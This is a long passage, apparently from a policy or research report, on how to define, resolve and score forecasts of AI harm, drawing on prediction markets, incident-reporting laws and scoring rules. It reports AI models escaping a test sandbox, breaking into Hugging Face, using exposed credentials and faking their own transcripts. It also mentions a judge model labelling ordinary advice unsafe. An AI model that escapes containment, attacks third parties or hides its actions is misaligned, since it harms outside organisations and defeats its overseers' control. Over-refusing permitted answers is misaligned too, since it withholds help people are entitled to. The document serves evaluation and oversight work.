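| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure rests on only 18 disputes. Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word also did badly, at 1.64%. Most questions about harm from AI are more like these markets than like markets settled by a price feed, since someone has to interpret a report.

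Some of the variation could come from the markets' subjects, so Mahrous and Di Pietro matched each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, calendar quarter and type of source. Within these groups, the odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional grade level of reading difficulty, based on word and sentence length. If that held over five grades, the odds would be about 2.8 times as high. In a separate analysis that adjusted for topic and quarter, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for those with a mechanical feed.

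A question is hard to resolve if it doesn't name a source. For example, a question about which company will have the "top AI model" at the end of the month has no answer until someone names a ranking. Even then, the company in first place may depend on the hour at which the resolver checks.

Markets with any clause about contingencies, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. But among the markets with such clauses, those that covered more contingencies had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that people add these clauses when they expect trouble, so the clauses are a sign of a risky question, and covering more contingencies may then help. Deleting the clauses because of the first result might therefore lead to more disputes.

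Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that all of these are associations. The person who writes a market chooses its subject, wording and source together, and a complicated subject may need long sentences. Rewriting a rule in shorter words might therefore reduce disputes by much less than 23% per grade, but it is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

Dispute rates don't measure how often markets resolve incorrectly. Among markets with a visible history, only 0.31% were disputed, but they accounted for 8.6% of the money traded, so a badly written rule may go unchallenged when little money is at stake. Markets that relied on paywalled or otherwise restricted sources had lower odds of dispute than those that relied on free public ones, perhaps because fewer traders could check the sources. A company's internal record of harm might appear undisputed for the same reason.

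We also can't tell in advance from the wording which particular markets will be disputed. The 5% of markets that looked riskiest at launch accounted for 27% of the disputes, but only about 1.7% of those markets were disputed. This risk ranking is still good enough to decide which criteria a second person should read first.

### AI agents that write and resolve questions

Writing criteria by hand is slow, and an evaluator may need thousands of scored cases. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web search for the whole job. Some agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and others then added precise criteria and checked each question.

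One of these checks was for whether the question was unambiguous, which is close to the clairvoyance test, and another was for whether an AI agent could find the answer. Only questions with top marks on both checks and on overall quality passed. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

Even at the drafting stage, the models invented resolution sources or wrote questions with outdated premises if they didn't search the web. One question was whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025, although its organizers had already moved it to 2026.

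Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, joined in when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 questions by hand and found that the agents had answered two incorrectly and had answered two others that they should have voided. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the agents resolve about 95% of questions correctly (the error rate could be from 1.6% to 9.8%) and that about 96% of the questions are well formed. Metaculus, where people write and edit the questions, has had to void about 8% of its questions.

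The expert voided three questions, all for lack of evidence. A US government shutdown stopped the data for one, and the named sources for the other two did not publish the figure. Even wording clear enough for a clairvoyant would not have made these questions usable. A writer can catch the problem of an unpublished figure by checking that the source has last year's figure before publishing the question.

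The agents also voided too few questions. On their own, the three Gemini agents would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the rules allowed that source. A harm record that relies on such agents should include a separate check that the evidence is admissible.

The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours. That makes automation attractive, but these questions concerned published events such as court rulings and interest rates, whereas much of the evidence about harm from an AI agent is in private logs. The people who hold those logs may have reasons not to share them.

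### One breach under several definitions

Lawmakers have also had to write criteria for harm from AI, because some laws require developers to report incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that the US Congress had not defined what counts as an incident, but California, New York and the EU have. A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shows how much their definitions differ.

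In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a test environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. There is no report of physical injury.

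The table gives the most likely verdict under each definition. The last row comes from the AI Incident Database, which is a public catalog, not a law. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's short definition of an incident.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a material rise in catastrophic risk | Disputed, probably not |
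| New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | No, if "property" means physical objects |
| EU Code of Practice | The above, or a serious cybersecurity breach to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Probably yes |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | Yes |

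If an evaluator had given the test a 20% chance of causing a harm event, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.04 under the definitions that exclude the breach and 0.64 under those that include it.

#### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines four categories of incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), applies them to the breach. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third category covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Treating 50 victims and $1 billion in damage as equally bad implies $20 million per victim, compared with $2 billion per death in the Forecasting Research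 Institute's survey.

The breach fits none of these, so it could qualify only as deception. For that, the model must have used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find all three conditions uncertain and the last one the hardest to meet. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 34%.

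Two readings of the second condition give opposite answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met, because OpenAI wanted to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The facts are not in dispute, but a clairvoyant would still have to ask what "this behavior" refers to.

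The evidence for the first condition changed over time. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later article, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, mentions that some agents had successfully faked their own transcripts. A resolver who closed the case in July would have had a weaker argument for deception than one who waited.

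The law may not cover the internal model mainly responsible for the breach. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether this model passed that threshold.

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Anyone counting the laws that cover the breach should therefore count their shared definition once.

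#### The European Union

An incident is serious under the EU AI Act if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table. Of these, LawAI considers only property harm plausible for this breach, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and kept it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

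The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches in an attempt to close this gap. The code is voluntary, though OpenAI has signed it, and neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether an attack by a model counts, or only an attack on one. LawAI argues that an attack by a model does count, because the guidelines mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model acts as the attacker by copying its own weights out of a secure environment. It is still unclear what makes a breach "serious".

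The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so timing also matters. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether a model on the market caused the incident may therefore depend on whether the incident started with the escape or with the break-in. The AI Incident Database's page on Hugging Face dates the incident to 11 July.

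#### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under all of these laws, the developer is the first to decide whether its own incident meets the definition. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's regulator. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the Ruby programming language's package registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason. If a label depends on the developer's report, the May incident would count as harmless.

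The reports are also hard to use as evidence because California exempts them from its public records law (text at Counsel Stack) and the public receives only an annual summary. The statement "OpenAI will report a critical safety incident to California in 2027" passes the clairvoyance test, but a resolver outside the government might never learn whether it came true.

Press statements are easier to get, but they change. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. If a question asked how many organizations the agents had broken into, the answer could have been one on 21 July and as many as five on 28 July, depending on whether logging in with exposed credentials counts as breaking in.

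### Listing observable events instead of harms

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the breach and similar incidents in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for advice on a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover them. The resulting recommendations, summarized in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting but are not yet law.

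LawAI's proposal for the new definition is to list events that a developer can observe and to make them reportable "whether or not harm results". The list has four entries:

- unauthorized access to, or changes to or copying of, the weights of an unreleased model
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

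Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage would also count if a model materially contributes to them and they fall within certain areas of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach would qualify under both the second and third entries.

LawAI's main argument is that developers can't apply the present test with confidence. It is hard to tell whether an incident shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, but a developer with good logs can tell whether its model attacked another company's server. Arnold and Llerena add that the current rule is backward because it requires a report only after someone has established the danger, when a government wants reports in order to find out how dangerous an incident was. The government will already know about an incident that has killed 50 people.

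Another possible advantage is that companies might be more willing to record that a model left its test environment than that it injured someone. According to an essay from the AI Incident Database, companies rarely share incident records because those records document harm, which a plaintiff has to prove in court. But a record that a model left its test environment could still help a plaintiff prove that it injured someone.

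The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* takes the other side, defending the law's clear and limited scope in a field that has not agreed on standards for dangerous behavior. Both sides accept that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations may become outdated, since more efficient training could produce equally dangerous models below it.

The drawback of a list like LawAI's is that it counts many events that harm nobody. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios. If each of those counts as circumventing the developer's controls, a developer who runs 10,000 such scenarios would have about 310 events to report. An exception for tests would remove them, but it would also remove the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. A better exception would cover only events whose effects stay inside the test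 environment.

The events on the list also need a unit for counting. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The resolver could count the attack as one incident, five compromised services or thousands of unauthorized commands, and an evaluator's score could differ greatly depending on the unit. The AI Incident Database's editorial guide addresses this by requiring each entry to be one specific event. AI must have been necessary for the event, and the harm must exceed "ordinary friction".

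A count of observable events also depends on how thoroughly the developer monitors for them. If a company improves its monitoring, its recorded rate may double even though its agents' behavior has not changed, and a company that stops monitoring will record no incidents. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Even with such a duty, an evaluator's scores from before and after a change in monitoring are not comparable.

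Wrongly counting an event as harm matters more for scoring than for reporting. An unnecessary report to a regulator takes up some staff time and can be ignored, but an event wrongly recorded as harm counts against every evaluator that called the action safe.

The listed events are only proxies for losses, so the record should have a column for each. The first records whether a listed event occurred, and a resolver can fill it in within days. The second records whether anyone suffered a loss above the threshold, and it stays open until the deadline for evidence. The Hugging Face breach would be a 1 in the first column. In the second, it would probably be a 1 at a threshold of $10,000, given the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, and a 0 at SB 53's threshold of $1 billion.

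## When a vague definition leaves nothing for a score to measure

Two careful accountants can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether "the agent caused serious harm", because the phrase sets no threshold they can check, such as $10,000. Until someone chooses between their readings, the case has no correct label, and any score depends on that choice as well as on the evaluator.

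### Four kinds of vagueness

In Bengio and colleagues' example of mental-health harm, "severe" has no clear threshold. Distress can range from a sleepless night to months in hospital, and a numerical threshold, such as "at least one night in hospital", gives a resolver a rule to apply. The rule is arbitrary near the line, since a patient who goes home at 11 p.m. may be as ill as one who stays until morning.

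"Property" in the EU's AI Act can mean physical objects alone or include data as well, and there is no scale between these two senses. The writer of a harm definition has to pick one, but may not notice the need to, because each reader finds their own sense obvious. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, cite a finding that more than half the questions in a widely used test set were underspecified.

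The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a harder problem in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956). When people disagree about what counts as art or democracy, each side thinks the other is misapplying a concept they share, and each has respectable arguments. Harm is plausibly such a concept, since philosophers defend many rival accounts of it. Suppose a woman gives up her religion after months of talking to a chatbot and is happier for it, but her family is sure that the chatbot has damaged her. A written definition can settle how to label her case without settling the dispute, and whoever rejects the definition will say that the score measures the wrong thing.

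Meanings also change over time. Nick Haslam argued in "Concept Creep" (2016) that psychology's concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, had spread to new kinds of behavior and to milder ones. Suppose reviewers call 10 of 100 conversations harmful in one year and 25 of 100 a few years later. An evaluator that learned from the early labels will seem to understate the risk by a factor of 2.5, even if the chatbot has not changed. To find the cause, the later reviewers could relabel the early conversations. If they call 16 of those harmful, about 6 of the 15 extra harms come from a change in meaning and the other 9 from a change in the conversations.

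### Two readings and two winners

Suppose an office agent carries out 100 tasks. Ten lose the company money, and another 15 waste staff time or embarrass someone. A narrow reading of "harm" counts only the 10, while a broad reading counts all 25. Each of three evaluators uses one probability for every task, and their Brier scores (lower is better) are as follows.

| Evaluator | Narrow reading, 10 harms | Broad reading, 25 harms |
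|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.0900 | 0.2100 |
| Always 17.5% | 0.0956 | 0.1931 |
| Always 25% | 0.1125 | 0.1875 |

The evaluator that estimates 10% ranks first under the narrow reading and last under the broad one, and the evaluator that estimates 25% ranks the other way around. If the criterion is only "harm", no undiscovered fact about the 100 tasks determines which estimate is better. The two evaluators may agree about the agent, since both could expect 10 financial losses and 15 lesser problems but differ in what they count as harm.

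Some comparisons come out the same on both readings. An evaluator that always estimates 50% scores 0.25 on both, worse than all three. Any constant forecast below 10% scores worse than 10% on either reading, and any above 25% scores worse than 25%. The order of two constant forecasts depends on the meaning of "harm" only if their midpoint lies between 10% and 25%.

An evaluator that can tell the tasks apart also does well whichever reading the scorer picks. Suppose it gives 90% to the ten tasks that lose money, 50% to the 15 doubtful ones and 2% to the rest. Its score is 0.0388 on both readings, much better than any constant forecast's. But about 97% of that penalty comes from the doubtful tasks, where the evaluator may have predicted exactly what would happen without knowing whether it would count as harm. Vagueness therefore matters most when evaluators are good or closely matched, which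 is when people most need a score to compare them.

### One ruling for every case

An evaluator that considers the two readings equally likely should answer 17.5%, which is 10% plus half of 15%. Its expected score, averaged over the two readings, is 0.144, compared with 0.150 for each of the others, so a proper scoring rule rewards this answer. But the evaluator will look miscalibrated whichever reading the scorer chooses, because its estimate will be 7.5 percentage points too high or too low.

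Doubt about individual cases usually averages out. If 10% of tasks are clear harms, 15% are doubtful, and a resolver tosses a separate coin for each doubtful one, the recorded harm rate will settle near 17.5% as tasks accumulate. But one ruling on the meaning of "harm" decides all the doubtful tasks together. The table gives the standard deviation of the recorded harm rate for this mix of tasks.

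| Tasks | A separate coin toss for each doubtful task | One ruling for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.19 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 7.5 points |

A million tasks give a very precise estimate of how often the agent loses money and how often it embarrasses someone, but only one observation of how the scorer reads the rule. A usual confidence interval treats the tasks as independent, so it would leave out the uncertainty about that reading.

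### A market on what "enter" meant

Polymarket traders bet on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The market opened on 18 March and drew $269 million in trades, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026). On 3 April, US special forces entered Iran to rescue the crew of a downed fighter jet. Nechepurenko compared seven news outlets and Wikipedia, which agreed on the date to within 12 hours. Traders disputed a Yes ruling twice before it became final on 9 April.

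No one disputed what the soldiers had done. Jan Czarnocki, a Swiss lawyer who had bet on No, said the contract was meant to assess the odds of "serious military intervention", such as boots on the ground or extended special-forces operations. The Week's *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (2026) quotes him and confirms that President Trump had not ordered a ground operation to seize Iran's uranium or its islands, which many people thought the market was about.

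The contract's wording favored Yes. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, special operations forces qualified if they deliberately entered Iran's land territory for operational purposes, including humanitarian ones. Downed pilots did not qualify, but that exception didn't cover their rescuers. The definition was therefore fairly precise, though the contract's headline suggested something else. *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, a forum post by the AI trading assistant Fi, reported that Yes was trading at 99.9% on 5 April with a challenge still open. Because the event was already over, the price by then was a forecast of the ruling.

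Earlier prices had mixed a forecast of the war with a forecast of the ruling. Take two invented traders who agree on a 5% chance of a large ground operation and a 30% chance of nothing more than a brief raid or rescue. One thinks there is a 10% chance that a raid would count, and the other thinks 90%. Their probabilities of Yes are

5% + 30% × 10% = 8%

5% + 30% × 90% = 32%.

After a Yes ruling, the first two traders' Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.46, although they made the same forecast about the war. A third trader who expected a full invasion with 60% probability and didn't consider raids would score 0.16, the best of the three, despite understanding the war least.

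Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses the same problem for methods that look for skilled or informed traders. One method compares a trader's profits with what random bets on the same events would have earned. Nechepurenko objects that it would class the people who bet on No as unskilled, when they were responding to public information about an ambiguous rule. This is somewhat overstated, since accounts are assessed on at least ten events, but the loss would still count against them. His own measure, the share of a price's total movement that happens before the news breaks, also cannot separate foresight about an event from foresight about how someone will interpret the criterion, and he doubts that the distinction is always meaningful.

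Traders in a later market bet on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran, and disagreed about what "permanent" meant. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* points out that trading continues during a dispute, so people can bet on how the arbitrators will rule. The arbitrators are holders of a digital token who vote on the answer, and those who vote against the majority lose part of their stake. According to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, this gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to vote. A trader is then predicting how the voters expect one another to vote. The arbitrators ruled that a permanent agreement had been signed on 15 June. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that attacks had continued and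 that some of the traders who lost were threatening to sue.

### Fixing a reading, or forecasting under several

The simplest remedy is to choose one reading before anyone makes a forecast. Every case then gets a 0 or a 1, every evaluator gets one score, and the evaluator in the earlier example no longer has to hedge at 17.5%. The best choice is usually the reading that matches the decision at stake. If a company blocks actions to avoid losing money, the narrow reading is right, even if embarrassment is also harm in a wider sense. One precaution, drawn from the Iran market, is to make a question's short title match its detailed rules, because some forecasters will read only the title.

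For a contested concept, though, a single reading may leave out what half the audience cares about. The evaluator can then give a separate forecast under each reading. An evaluator that forecasts 10% under the narrow reading and 25% under the broad one scores 0.0900 and 0.1875, the best result in each column of the table above. Both scores are proper. As with loss thresholds, consistency requires that the broad forecast be no lower than the narrow one.

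Three vague terms with two senses each give eight readings, and a resolver would have to label every case under all of them. Using only the strictest and loosest readings is a reasonable compromise that limits the extra work.

If the evaluators gave only one number, the scorer can still calculate a score under each reading and report the range. Changing a case from harmless to harmful changes its penalty from p² to (1 − p)², a difference of

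(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p.

Counting all 15 doubtful tasks as harms adds 0.8 per task to the total for the evaluator that always estimates 10%, which raises its average from 0.09 to 0.21. The increase is 0.5 per task for the evaluator that always estimates 25%. An evaluator that gives a doubtful case more than 50% gets a better score if that case counts as a harm, so a reading that counts only some of the doubtful cases as harms could put its score outside the reported range.

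Overlapping score ranges are easy to misinterpret. An evaluator that always says 5% has a range of 0.0925 to 0.2275, and one that always says 10% has a range of 0.09 to 0.21. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the second evaluator scores better under both readings of the definition, by 0.0025 and 0.0175. The scorer should therefore report the difference between two evaluators' scores under each reading, and call the ranking unsettled only if the sign of that difference changes.

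### A third outcome, or no outcome

Another option is to let the resolver record doubtful cases as "indeterminate" and ask the evaluator for three probabilities. In the example, a good answer is 75% harmless, 15% indeterminate and 10% harmful. The ranked probability score can score this answer, with "indeterminate" as the middle outcome. It averages the Brier scores for "at least indeterminate" (the broad reading) and "harmful" (the narrow reading), which gives (0.1875 + 0.0900)/2 = 0.139. Adding a third outcome is therefore the same as forecasting under both readings and averaging the two scores.

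The "indeterminate" category is also vague. One resolver may use it for an email that slightly embarrassed a manager, and another may call that email harmless. Resolvers can also use the category to avoid any hard decision, so the criteria should specify what makes a case indeterminate, for example that it counts as harm on the broad reading but not on the narrow one.

Voiding the 15 doubtful tasks is not neutral. Of the remaining 85 tasks, 10 are harmful (11.8%). The evaluator that estimates 10% scores 0.104 and the one that estimates 25% scores 0.121, so voiding gives the same ranking as the narrow reading without anyone having argued for it. Voiding also removes the hardest cases, so the score of the evaluator that could tell the tasks apart improves from 0.0388 to 0.0015. A reader who saw only the second figure would think that evaluator was nearly perfect.

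Voiding unclear cases also changes which forecast scores best. An evaluator does best by stating the probability of harm given that the case turns out to be clear. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of clear harm, a 5% chance of being clearly harmless and a 90% chance of an unclear result. The best report is 5/(5 + 5) = 50%. A guardrail that treated this as a 50% chance of harm overall would leave out the 90% chance of an unclear result.

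### Interval forecasts

An evaluator torn between 10% and 25% might prefer to say "10% to 25%", but a range is hard to score. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, studied the commercial model Jev on true-or-false questions constructed so that he knew their exact probabilities. He estimated how much of each answer belonged to "true", "uncertain" and "false". An answer with shares of 40%, 37% and 23% means that the probability lies between 40% and 77%. His score is 1 if the interval contains the correct probability, and otherwise 1 minus the distance from that probability to the interval.

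The intervals scored 0.931 on average, compared with 0.880 for Jev's single probabilities after a correction. But they were 29 percentage points wide on average, and an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score on every question. If the correct probabilities were spread evenly, even a fixed interval of the same width centered on 50% would average about 0.87. Porcedda acknowledges that wider intervals have an advantage and argues that the score must always be reported with the width. His "uncertain" share represents the model's doubt about questions that have definite answers, so it doesn't show whether a question lacks one.

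Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in "Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities" (2012) that no scoring rule that returns a single real number is strictly proper for interval forecasts. Adding a penalty for the interval's width therefore cannot make such a rule strictly proper.

A scoring rule gives each report two possible penalties, one if harm occurs and one if it does not. Under the Brier score, the penalties for a report of 17.5% are 0.825² = 0.681 and 0.175² = 0.031. If the interval from 10% to 25% gets the same two penalties, the rule cannot distinguish it from the single number. If the interval's penalties are both slightly higher, say 0.691 and 0.041, a report of 17.5% scores better whether or not harm occurs, so nobody has a reason to report the interval. If they are both lower, an evaluator who believes the probability is exactly 17.5% gets a better score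 by reporting the interval and pretending to be unsure.

Raising one penalty and lowering the other doesn't help. The pairs ((1 − p)², p²) form a curve as p runs from 0 to 1. A pair above the curve is worse than the penalties for some single number in at least one outcome and better in neither, while a pair below it gives an evaluator with some exact belief a reason to misreport that belief.

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose scoring intervals in ordered steps, with later steps breaking ties in earlier ones. Their method assumes that the forecaster follows a particular cautious decision rule, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI model. The method is also unnecessary when the interval comes from two readings of the definition, because "10% to 25%" is then two exact forecasts, one for each reading, with no indication of which is which.

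### A probability for each reading

Cole and colleagues separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer, and combine them by averaging:

P(harm) = sum over readings of P(reading) × P(harm given that reading).

With equal weights on the narrow and broad readings, this gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%.

In rough outline, Scientist AI would let a designer describe the harm event H in ordinary language, and its Predictor would keep several interpretations instead of settling on one. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor not confidently exclude the intended interpretation unless the data logically rule it out. Any remaining ambiguity becomes part of the estimated risk, and a dangerous interpretation makes the guardrail more likely to withhold an answer.

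Suppose withholding an answer leaves a 1% risk of harm on either reading of the definition. Releasing it raises the risk to 1.1% on the narrow reading and 5% on the broad one, and the guardrail blocks any rise in log-odds of 0.5 or more. If the two readings have equal weight, the risk after release is 3.05%, a log-odds rise of 1.14, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If the broad reading has a weight of only 10%, the risk is 1.49%, a log-odds rise of 0.40, so the guardrail releases it. The method's protection therefore depends on the weight given to the broad reading.

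A stricter approach follows from the earlier paper on guardrails, in which Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold rival theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates can understate the danger, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's. Bengio and colleagues then adjust for how plausible each theory is. A designer could do the same with readings of the definition, and block an answer if it is too dangerous under any reading with a weight of at least, say, 5%. In the example, the guardrail would then withhold the answer under either set of weights.

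These methods work because choosing whether to allow an action doesn't require establishing which reading is correct. If the action is safe on every plausible reading, the guardrail can allow it, and if the readings disagree, the guardrail can block it as a precaution. This blocks some actions unnecessarily, but that is often an acceptable tradeoff.

A scorer has no cautious way to choose between the narrow and broad readings of harm. If the scorer averages the Brier scores from the two readings, with weight w on the broad one, the constant forecast with the best average is 10% + 15% × w. An evaluator that says 10% wins when w = 0, one that says 17.5% wins when w = 0.5, and one that says 25% wins when w = 1. If each evaluator supplied its own weights, all three could come first. An outside scorer has to choose w, and that is as much a decision about what harm means as choosing one reading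 would be.

More data would not necessarily settle the weights either. The earlier paper proves that the probability of the true theory approaches 1 with enough independent observations, assuming that no two theories predict the same pattern of observations. But the narrow and broad readings predict the same logs, invoices and complaints, and differ only in which of these count as harm. What people write about harm is evidence of how they use the word, so it could shift the weights. But if half of them use it narrowly and half broadly, more of their writing would only give a more precise estimate of that split.

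Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to statements that are definitely true or false. They convert other statements into ones about what someone said or prefers, so that "Red is the best color" becomes "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". A scorer can do the same with a contested harm by replacing "the chatbot harmed her" with "the review panel will rule that the chatbot harmed her", which will turn out to be definitely true or false. A good score then shows that an evaluator predicts the panel's rulings well, which reflects skill at predicting harm only to the extent that the panel judges harm correctly.

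### Degrees of belief in borderline claims

Philosophers disagree about what number, if any, a person should give to a claim that is neither clearly true nor clearly false. For example, someone might know everything about an outage and still regard it as a borderline case of "serious".

In "Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle" (2000), Hartry Field would have an evaluator in a borderline case give no credence to either "it was serious" or "it was not serious". For a task drawn at random from the 100 above, with the 15 doubtful ones as borderline cases, this means 10% for harm and 75% for no harm. On his account, the missing 15% is not an error. A Brier score for a yes-or-no event can't represent the missing 15%, because it treats any probability not assigned to harm as a forecast of no harm.

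Dorothy Edgington's "Vagueness by Degrees" (1997) gives borderline claims a degree of closeness to clear truth, and these degrees follow the laws of probability. If the claim of harm is halfway to clear truth for each of the 15 tasks, the figure for a random task is 10% + 0.5 × 15% = 17.5%. A scorer could even record 0.5 as the outcome for each of the 15, but someone would still have to decide that they were halfway and not, say, a third of the way.

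Stephen Schiffer, in "Vagueness and Partial Belief" (2000), argues that half-believing a borderline claim is a different state of mind from being unsure of a fact, and follows different rules. If an outage is a borderline case of "serious" and, independently, a borderline case of "caused by the agent", ordinary probability gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for both together. On Schiffer's account, belief in both can stay at 50%. A guardrail with a 30% threshold would allow the action at 25% and block it at 50%.

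An evaluator's instructions should therefore define the number it gives. If that number is defined as the probability that a named resolver will enter a 1 under written criteria, all three philosophers can use ordinary probability, because what the resolver enters is a plain fact even when the harm is not.

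## Who labels the outcome, and what their disagreement means

The forecast "the resolver will enter a 1" has a definite outcome, but it depends on who the resolver is. A crowd worker, a specialist, a committee and an AI model can read the same log under the same criteria and enter different labels. Before relying on any of these resolvers, the scorer needs a way to measure how well they agree.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

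Percentage agreement is the share of cases to which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand but misleading when harm is rare. Suppose Ann and Ben review the same 1,000 actions by an agent and each flag 20 as harmful, but only 10 actions are on both lists. Their percentage agreement is 98%, even though each of them flagged only half of the actions the other considered harmful.

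| | Ben: harm | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: harm | 10 | 10 |
| Ann: harmless | 10 | 970 |

Ann and Ben agree on 980 of the 1,000 actions, or 98%, but Ben flags only half of the actions Ann flags. Even if each had flagged 20 actions at random, they would have agreed on about 96%, because nearly every action is labeled "harmless".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

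κ = (P − C)/(1 − C).

Here C = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so κ = (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. Ann and Ben's agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement and D_e is the rate expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the cases. For Ann and Ben, D_o is 0.02 and D_e is 0.0392, so alpha is also 0.49. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of labellers, with missing labels, and with graded scales, where a gap of three grades can count as a bigger disagreement than a gap of one.

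Kappa and alpha also depend on the base rate. Suppose two labellers each catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.80 if half the cases are harmful and 0.42 if 1% are, although their skill is the same. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of harm is therefore risky.

It helps to report both percent agreement and a chance-corrected statistic such as alpha, because one can be high while the other is low. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI models' verdicts on whether the same chatbot answers were safe. On English queries about violence, crime and similar subjects, the verdicts matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On requests for financial advice, hiring decisions and the like, they matched 74% of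 the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice. A single outlier can push alpha below zero while percent agreement stays fairly high. If five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls 80% of them unsafe, the average pair still agrees on 73% of answers.

### Crowd raters and specialists

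Crowd raters are cheap enough that several can label each case. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, paid native speakers $12 an hour and had ten of them check each sampled item. If each label took a minute, ten would cost $2. Individual raters matched the dataset's AI-generated labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% when they judged a model's response.

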